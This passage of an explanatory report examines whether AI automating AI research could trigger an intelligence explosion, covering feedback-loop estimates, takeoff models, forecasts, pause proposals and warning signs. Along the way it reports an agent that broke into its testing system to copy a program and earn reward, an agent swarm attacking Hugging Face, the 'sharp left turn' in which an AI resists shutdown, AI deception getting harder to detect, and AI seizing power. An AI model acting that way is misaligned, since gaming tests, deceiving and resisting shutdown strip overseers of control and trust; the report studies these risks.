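The claim is limited by how much help the agents still needed from people. Over six months, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that an agent completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

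OpenAI found that its agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of most lengths. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. Both can be right, because researchers choose jobs they expect an agent to manage, so its success rate can rise while the hardest problems remain out of reach.

### What agents find by themselves

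Those hard problems still include some debugging. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*.

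Agents look much less impressive when people have already made the easy improvements. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated from interviews that each further gain of 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500.

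METR then had six AI models try to improve the record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. METR estimates that people with the same budget would have improved the record by about 4 per cent, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

This may be easier to reconcile with Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup than it seems, because Anthropic's test starts from code that leaves a lot of room for improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot fills baskets quickly in a new orchard but finds very little in one that people have been picking for years. A large early gain from AI research may therefore reflect how many easy improvements remained more than how fast AI will go on finding them.

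Open-ended research has no such fixed target, so other researchers have to judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

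Chan and colleagues mention a more successful case, in which an automated system proposed ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have looser standards than the conference itself. Two papers and one workshop are too few to show how often agents would succeed, but together with OpenAI's figures they suggest that agents are better at carrying out research than at identifying what would make it worthwhile.

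### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether their feedback loop has passed the threshold of 1. They divided the loop into three links: how much software improves with extra research effort, how much AI capability rises with better software, and how much research effort grows with more capable AI.

They use a value of 1 for the first link, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the second link, they use Epoch's capabilities index. On Epoch's estimates, software that is 1 per cent more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, roughly half of the index's recent yearly rise. Larger training runs account for much of the rest.

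Raising the index by one point therefore requires software that is about 15 per cent more efficient. For the loop to accelerate by itself, each one-point gain must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has made research about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared. That is about 60 per cent of the required gain, though they think the loop has been getting stronger.

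Even a loop with a strength of 0.6 eventually makes software improve 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop, according to the formula for a reactor below the critical point. This assumes that people keep adding researchers and computers at the same rate.

The 9 per cent is the least reliable number in the calculation. A gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points, which is about a year of recent progress. If people who said that AI had made them four times as productive were only twice as productive, the gain would be just over 4 per cent a point, and the loop would have less than a third of the strength it needs.

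Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate this link from spending. By older estimates, raising an AI researcher's score by one point has about the same effect as adding 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers at the original score. If running AI researchers took up a third of a company's research budget, one point would add only 5 to 10 per cent to its total research effort. For one point to add 15 per cent, they would have to take up at least half of the budget. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. But it may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

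Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the link from AI capability back to research, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it, though they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this rather than a measurement of their own.

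### Published estimates of *r*

For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r*, the returns to research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of published growth rates.

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI software improves. One is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, others are 3- and 3.5-fold, and a recent one is tenfold when it includes every stage of development. Research effort is just as hard to measure. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, while the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. The table gives the value of *r* that follows from each combination.

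| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r* if effort doubles each year | *r* if effort grows 3.3-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The same choice could reverse the conclusion about the feedback loop. If *r* is 0.9, an extra index point has to make research about 17 per cent more productive for growth to accelerate. If *r* is 1.9, the required gain is only 8 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would be enough.

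Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a more careful estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used historical data on three areas of AI research and measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in each area. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but Chan and colleagues also give the 90 per cent ranges, which are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two ranges extend below 1, and the third starts just above it.

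Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would mean if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

This result relies on an average value of 1.40 for *λ*, which measures how much extra effort helps. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than a doubling. A value this high may mean that something else was also growing and its effect was wrongly attributed to researchers. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, and if *r* were below 1, it would never happen.

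Computing power is the most obvious possible bottleneck. If researchers and computing power both tripled each year, software efficiency also tripled, and progress depended equally on both inputs, *r* would be 1 for the two together. But in a software explosion, the number of AI researchers rises while computing power stays the same. Researchers alone would have an *r* of 0.5, so the loop would slow down. Some improvements also bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings fairly small gains unless developers train with a lot of computing power.

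Other problems with the data could mean *r* is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways to use tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. Using the number of paper authors to measure research effort can push the result either way, since it may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also mattered.

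A more basic problem is that the existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one, and nobody knows whether research brings the same returns in running models as in training them. The data also come from a period when research effort grew much more slowly than it would after full automation, so even a precise estimate of *r* for the past ten years might not hold if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold.

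### Can more researchers replace more chips?

If AI could do everything a top researcher does and cost no more to run than today's models, a leading company could have the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and that an AI agent doing research produces about 500,000 in the equivalent of a person's working day. That would be enough for 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what now serves its customers, would go to research. It doesn't account for how much the researchers could do if they had to share the computers they needed for experiments.

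Whitfill and Wu tried to answer that question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies divided their resources between researchers and computing power as the relative prices of the two changed. If a company can replace one with the other, it should move strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they measured computing power. When they counted the computing power available for research, it looked like a good substitute for labour. But experiments may have to grow with the largest models. In that case, a company with ten times as much computing power can run no more full-sized experiments than before if its models also need ten times as much to train. When they allowed for this, labour and computing power looked like complements, which would rule out a software explosion. Chan and colleagues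 note that more efficient software would not remove the problem, because it reduces the computing power each experiment needs but also leads developers to train more ambitious models.

So the dispute depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough. Scaling laws already let researchers predict some properties of a large model from much smaller ones, but researchers who relied only on small experiments would have undervalued the transformer.

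Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest that its researchers could already use more computing power than they have. When the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra and similar models fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. This shows that computing power is scarce, but not that progress would stop without more of it, because a company could get most of the benefit from the few experiments it runs first.

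Companies could measure this directly by giving some teams more researchers and others more chips, though the experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. But doubling the researchers raises progress by 33 per cent under the harmonic mean and by 41 per cent under the square root, and few managers could tell these apart. The gap is wider with ten times the researchers, when progress would be 1.8 times as fast under the harmonic mean and 3.2 times as fast under the square root. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour in such experiments, which would make a tenfold increase much easier to arrange.

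## When danger would arrive under each view

A forecaster who holds the steady-dial view can estimate when danger would arrive by extending the current trend. Suppose a dangerous system would need 1,000 times as much computing power and software efficiency, combined, as today's best, and that the combination grows tenfold a year. The system would then be three years away. If it needed 10,000 times as much, it would be four years away, so even a tenfold underestimate would move the date by only one year.

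If a component is missing, extending the line is very little help in predicting the date, because nobody knows how close anyone is to finding that component. A forecaster can only guess the yearly chance of discovery. At 5 per cent a year, there is an even chance that someone finds it within about 13 years. That period falls to about three years at 20 per cent and rises to about 34 at 2 per cent. A year without a discovery hardly changes the forecast. Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years is a guess of this kind.

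On the tipping-point view, when danger arrives depends on how quickly progress speeds up. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away at today's pace of progress. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago, though *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times. If the same speed-up happened every year, the wait would fall from ten years to 4.9 at the bottom of that range and 2.3 at the top.

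### Would a slower takeoff bring danger sooner?

Christiano wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Everyone in the debate agreed that superintelligence would transform the world, so he thought they mainly disagreed about the years before it. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, for example, AI has already changed the world a great deal by 2037 in a slow takeoff, while 2037 is still fairly ordinary in a sudden one.

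Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. In the transcript of his discussion with Christiano, he objects that the two sides don't share a fixed date for superintelligence, because the date depends on how intelligence grows with effort, which they disagreed about. On the graph he thought correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and it peaks later. People who expected a slow takeoff also tended to expect large effects later than he did.

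Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what to hold constant. Christiano's claim is true if we compare two worlds in which superintelligence is equally hard to build. Yudkowsky was comparing what two groups of people believed, and those who expected a sudden change often also thought superintelligence was easier to build.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He counted a task as soon as AI was capable of it, even if no company had put AI to use on it.

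Davidson's model ranks AI systems by "effective compute", which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define as the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He was very unsure, and according to Astral Codex Ten his range ran from ten times to a billion times.

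The length of takeoff then depends on how quickly developers can increase effective compute. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought the rate would probably be above fivefold and could reach a hundredfold.

Two feedback loops raise the rate. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI takes over some of the work of improving software and chips. Davidson cautiously guessed that AI would be doing 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the start of the interval, making research about 1.3 times as fast. A bolder guess was 40 per cent of the tasks, making research 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, the interval was about two and a half times as long without automation.

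The model also allows for bottlenecks. Davidson's setting for combining labour and computing power lies between the harmonic mean and the square root described earlier. With equal weight on the two inputs, unlimited labour and fixed computing power would make progress at most four times as fast under this setting, compared with twice as fast under the harmonic mean.

Davidson's probabilities assume that someone builds AI able to do all cognitive tasks by 2100. He gave a second set for AI research alone. A third set assumes that such AI needs far less computation, about 10³¹ operations instead of his median estimate of 10³⁶ with 2020 algorithms.

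| Time from 20 to 100 per cent | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in AI research | All cognitive tasks, if AI is easier to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The interval is longer for AI research because he expected AI to reach 20 per cent of AI research tasks before it reached 20 per cent of tasks in the whole economy. He called his 10 per cent probability of an interval under three months especially shaky.

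He also gave about a 40 per cent chance that takeoff would last more than five years. AI might do a fifth of all tasks through its speed and memory while still being far from able to do the rest. As a precedent, most people in 1700 worked in farming, and machines may since have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that were far from able to do them all.

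Davidson's central forecast was human-level AI in about 2043. Astral Codex Ten tried an online version of the model and found that the date changed easily with the assumptions, but the burst of rapid progress was harder to remove. The burst disappeared if adding researchers hardly helped, if bottlenecks were severe, or if the model was run on its "conservative" settings. Astral Codex Ten also suspected that forecasters adjust models like this until the date matches prevailing opinion. The model is therefore more useful for comparing the shapes of possible takeoffs than for predicting a year.

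Davidson's model mostly represents the tipping-point view. He put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at only about 6 per cent, and said this was not the main focus of his research. A new method that worked far better than today's would make the model's arguments about computing power irrelevant, so the model is of little use to someone who expects one.

The model also supports each side of the dispute over slow takeoffs, but under different assumptions. If the difficulty of human-level AI is held constant, shortening takeoff by two years delays AI that can do a fifth of all tasks by five years and human-level AI by three, which supports Christiano. But if human-level AI is easier to build than Davidson assumed, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster, as Yudkowsky expected.

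Some of Davidson's assumptions soon looked outdated. He guessed that investors would fully recognise AI's importance in about 2034. Within months of the report's publication, Astral Codex Ten described that date as far too late. Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier model he had extended, moved her central estimate for human-level AI from about 2050 to 2040, partly because of his report. In 2023, Davidson thought that AI could not readily do even 1 per cent of cognitive tasks and was unlikely to reach human level by 2030. He later co-wrote Forethought's study of three feedback loops, which gives the software loop only about an even chance of accelerating by itself.

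### Danger before economic growth

Kokotajlo argued that economic output is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He cared most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI has to spread through thousands of firms to speed up the economy, but it only has to overcome its opponents to seize power, which might take different abilities. Kokotajlo saw no reason for the point of no return to coincide with faster economic growth, and thought the point of no return would probably come first.

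Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and controlled the world's main sea routes, and anyone else would have found this very hard to reverse. Yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this comparison. It shows that power can shift before output does, but the shift took two centuries, and many people on the losing side could see it happening.

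New technology can reduce growth at first, while firms pay to reorganise. Christiano heard Kokotajlo's argument and still expected growth to come first, because he thought companies could turn new AI into products within months. Davidson mostly agreed with Christiano. He gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI could disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy. That sum corresponds to about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60 per cent of them before it could disempower humanity.

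Even if growth comes first, it may not come much earlier. Suppose people produce 100 units of output every year, and AI adds 0.1 units at the start and triples its output each year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 100.9 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 108.1 | 5% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 124.3 | 15% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 172.9 | 39% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 318.7 | 84% |
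| 8 | 656.1 | 756.1 | 137% |

Total output triples between years 3 and 7, before the first year in which it doubles, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's output-doubling test. But if AI became able to overpower people in year 4, economists would have seen only one year of unusually high growth. If this happened in year 6, they would have seen growth of 39 per cent, and everyone would know that something extraordinary was happening.

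The example treats AI output as a simple addition to what people produce. Growth would appear earlier if people and AI achieved more together than separately, and later if regulators kept AI out of most industries.

### What a lead is worth

*Transformer*'s "The many contradictions of Jensen Huang" estimated in April 2026 that American developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones because they had roughly ten times as much computing power. On the steady-dial view, if a new model can find security flaws in power stations, the leading country has about seven months to repair its own before others have a similar model. *Transformer* considers even a short lead critical for this reason. But the follower still reaches each level about seven months later, and neither country gains a permanent advantage.

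On the missing-gear view, a seven-month lead in today's systems may matter very little, because the decisive discovery could come from a group that nobody ranks. After the discovery, though, a lead of days might decide the outcome, as in Yudkowsky's example of a project seven days ahead.

On the tipping-point view, a constant lead in months becomes a growing lead in capability. Suppose AI software takes six months to double in efficiency, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. A rival follows the same path three months behind. Three months after the start, the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. The ratio is 2.3 when the leader finishes its fifth doubling and almost 8 when it finishes its tenth, less than seven months later.

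The calculation leaves out theft and copying, which would narrow the gap. It also assumes that the leader never stops to check its work. However large its advantage in capability, the leader would have only three months to spend on safety, and using them all would erase that advantage. The temptation to keep going instead would grow with the advantage.

### What a pause would do

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of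 dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed slowing AI development without halting it. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries too. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI.

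If effort drives progress, a slowdown can delay dangerous AI by years. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and dangerous AI is five years away at those rates. If governments stopped the largest runs from growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, dangerous AI would be about 12 years away. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, though, because researchers could no longer test them at ever larger scales.

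The effect of a pause depends heavily on its details. If companies stopped training new models for two years but kept buying chips, and the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, they would have 11 times as many chips when the pause ended. They could use them all at once, so the pause would have created an overhang and turned a smooth rise into a jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon, and that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. If a year during takeoff is worth two years before it, a pause that adds one year before takeoff but shortens takeoff by six months has no net benefit.

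A limit on large training runs would do even less to delay the discovery of a missing component. Someone could still find it on a small computer, and the limit would leave more idle chips to run it on. Amodei's point about bacteria would also apply to today's language models, because a year spent studying them might teach researchers little about AI that worked differently. Only a pause that covered the search for new methods would delay the discovery, and governments would find it very hard to know who was searching.

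On the tipping-point view, the most important question is whether the pause stops AI from doing AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of several such measures.

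| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic committed to trying the 14-day period as an experiment. In Lifland's model, delaying a single large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though he thought this figure slightly too low. A waiting period has a much larger effect because it applies again each time a company has a better model. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on a model in which AI's own research soon drives most of the progress.

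Lifland thinks developers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and that the world needs many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. "Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development," in *The Indian Express*, reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States, and that he supports limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

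If the April estimate of seven months is still about right, an extra year or two would be longer than the American lead. The United States could not take that much time alone and stay ahead unless chip limits lengthened the lead considerably. Amodei's plan therefore depends much more than it first appears on an agreement with China, which he calls harder to achieve.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

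The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, became famous for depicting an intelligence explosion in 2027. In December 2025, its revised model gave May 2031 as the central date for AI that could program with almost no help, and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki attributes the delay of about four years to limits such as electricity, data centres and chips, which the new model represented in more detail (*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 2026).

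In November 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

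METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the company's twofold speed-up. From this, the team calculated that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast reflects the tipping-point view because it assumes that this speed-up will grow as AI improves.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. *Mother Jones' The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts, saying they could help competitors. METR had spent 11 weeks at the company and seen far more than it could publish.

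In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up Anthropic's research but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data it needs to master law, management or biology, and METR's report contains no evidence either way. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from that used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, some of the recent acceleration fits the steady-dial view and would fade if companies stopped adding chips.

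Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. He compared forecasts with OpenAI's figures on the tasks its agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, the length of those tasks grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based only on test scores, though OpenAI's figures also depend on which jobs its staff give the agents.

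Some people who share the project's general view are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano is now more alarmed than either thezvi or the project. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause until safety and security are much better. His new warning is consistent with his 2018 essay, in which he also expected growth to explode eventually. Mother Jones notes that even most people who worry about such disasters still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

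AI researchers have given much later dates in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports on AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that nothing seriously disrupted science. This test is harder than doing all white-collar work because it includes physical tasks, which partly explains the gap of about twenty years between the survey and the AI Futures Project's forecast.

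Each person surveyed answers from their own view, so the survey does not assume any of the three. A date in the 2040s could come from someone who expects steady progress and lasting bottlenecks, or from someone who thinks AI needs a discovery that may take decades. The researchers also answered three years before the events that changed many minds in the autumn of 2026, and their dates had already shifted since a similar survey in 2022, which put the even chance at 2060.

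## Whether danger would be seen in advance

A warning prevents harm only if there is a sign of the danger, someone recognises what the sign means, and someone with the power to respond does so in time. If each of these happens four times in five, all three happen only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), so a society can be fairly good at every step and still fail to prevent harm.

Each of the three views of AI progress suggests a different reason people might fail to respond to danger in time. On the missing-gear view, there may be no warning signs, because a system that lacks only the last component may look harmless. On the steady-dial view, there should be plenty of signs, and the most likely failure is that people get used to them or have no reason to act. On the tipping-point view, there should also be signs, much as the readings in Fermi's reactor rose before the reaction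 sustained itself, but people would have less and less time to respond.

### Why no alarm might sound

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded to the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, concluded that fear of looking foolish holds people back more than doubt about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because even if there are warning signs, people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

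Even inventors have often failed to see that their own inventions were close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Outsiders are even less likely to see an invention coming, because they judge by what they know, and its date depends on what the best-informed people know. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, including the last.

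Yudkowsky once spoke to a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 per cent on a test of common-sense language puzzles. A few months later, researchers made a large and unexpected advance on the puzzles, though scores remained below 80 per cent.

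He also expected people to explain away each milestone. When the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer could play chess without general intelligence. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* cites a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as one result that could serve as an alarm if experts agreed on what it meant. AI systems have reached that standard, but experts still disagree about how close AGI is.

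This argument is about recognising signs, so it applies to smooth progress as well as to sudden change. The missing-gear view adds the possibility that the public will have no signs to recognise, as would happen if Byrnes is right that brain-like AI will look unimpressive until it is nearly finished.

Grace (2021) replied that Yudkowsky was wrong about how fire alarms work. People often ignore them, and in one experiment participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang. According to a reader's summary posted with *Beyond fire alarms*, she concluded that it doesn't matter much whether AI has an alarm. She also pointed to dangers such as the hole in the ozone layer, where people took precautions without any single moment when worrying became respectable.

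Events in 2026 partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing the danger until the end, but Amodei has publicly called for slower progress. Concern has spread without an agreed alarm, which is consistent with Grace's argument. Yet informed people still disagree by decades about when AI will match humans, the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky predicted.

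People could also build less ambitious alarms. *Security mindset, fire alarms and trigger signatures* discusses which useful alarms they could build with what they already know. For example, even without agreement about AGI, a company could decide in advance to stop a test whenever an AI reaches a computer it has no permission to use.

### Safety methods that fail when abilities broaden

Signs can also be misleading. In his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in games and simulations. They learn to follow instructions, to let people switch them off and to answer moral questions well, and the company concludes that safety was easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Its good behaviour does not extend to these new situations, and it begins to resist being switched off.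 Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

He thinks abilities spread more easily than good behaviour because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. An AI that learns those lessons in one field can use them in others. He sees no comparable process that would bring its goals closer to what its developers want. His example is again human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire helped them do that. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they still had the same desires, but they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

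Soares expects AI systems to keep improving on tests of alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) up to the turn. He admits that, inconveniently, people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence much better, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn. But he does not specify those levels, which makes his claim hard to test.

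One reply is that evolution is a poor model for AI development. Pope's argument that the human jump had causes specific to evolution applies here too. Developers can test and retrain every model, whereas evolution had no mechanism for detecting that human desires no longer led to more descendants and then correcting those desires.

Others think alignment will spread further than abilities. Beren Millidge argued this in 2024, partly on the grounds that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. A language model also learns a great deal about people's values from their writing, long before it can do much in the world. Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, which is mostly pessimistic, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people keep checking an AI's work, they can correct it in unfamiliar situations. An AI that develops its own ideas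 for a long time without supervision may reach situations that its training never covered.

Soares may be right that good behaviour spreads less easily than ability, even if abilities never broaden suddenly. But if abilities broadened gradually, developers would see small failures each time a system entered a new field, and those failures would be warnings. His prediction that there will be no useful warning therefore depends heavily on abilities broadening suddenly.

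### Milder faults in weaker systems

If the steady picture is right, the predecessor of a dangerous system should have many of the same faults but do less damage. Developers can then study and correct those faults, and check whether the corrections work on the next system.

A good example is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. About ten years ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Later, language models found answers on public websites or in a program's saved history. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one recent agent, asked to recreate a program, broke into its testing system, copied the original, and received a high reward.

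Researchers had a decade of mostly harmless examples before the fault became dangerous, as the steady-dial view predicts, but they still hadn't eliminated it. Early warning gives people a chance to correct a fault but doesn't guarantee that they can.

Fixes also have to keep up with new models. Suppose developers need nine months to fix a fault. If they build a stronger model once a year, the fix is ready for the next one, but if they build one every three months, two stronger models will already be running before it is ready. On the tipping-point view, the time between models keeps shrinking, so developers could see every fault early and still fall further behind. AI might help them find fixes faster, but only if they could trust its help.

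Some faults may become harder to see as AI improves. A weak AI that tries to deceive people usually does it badly, and they notice. If developers train it until they no longer see any deception, they may have made it honest or just made it better at deceiving them. Their tests could give the same results in both cases.

### Harm with no alarming moment

Some people who expect gradual progress doubt that it will provide a clear warning. "What failure looks like" (Christiano, 2019) describes a disaster made up of many small changes. AI improves fastest at goals people can measure, which are not quite the goals they care about. For example, a city wants less crime but can more easily count reported crimes, so an AI rewarded for lowering the count might discourage victims from reporting. As AI takes over more decisions, the figures improve, but actual conditions may not, and people depend on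 AI to tell them the difference. Many are getting richer, and thoughtful people disagree about whether things are going well.

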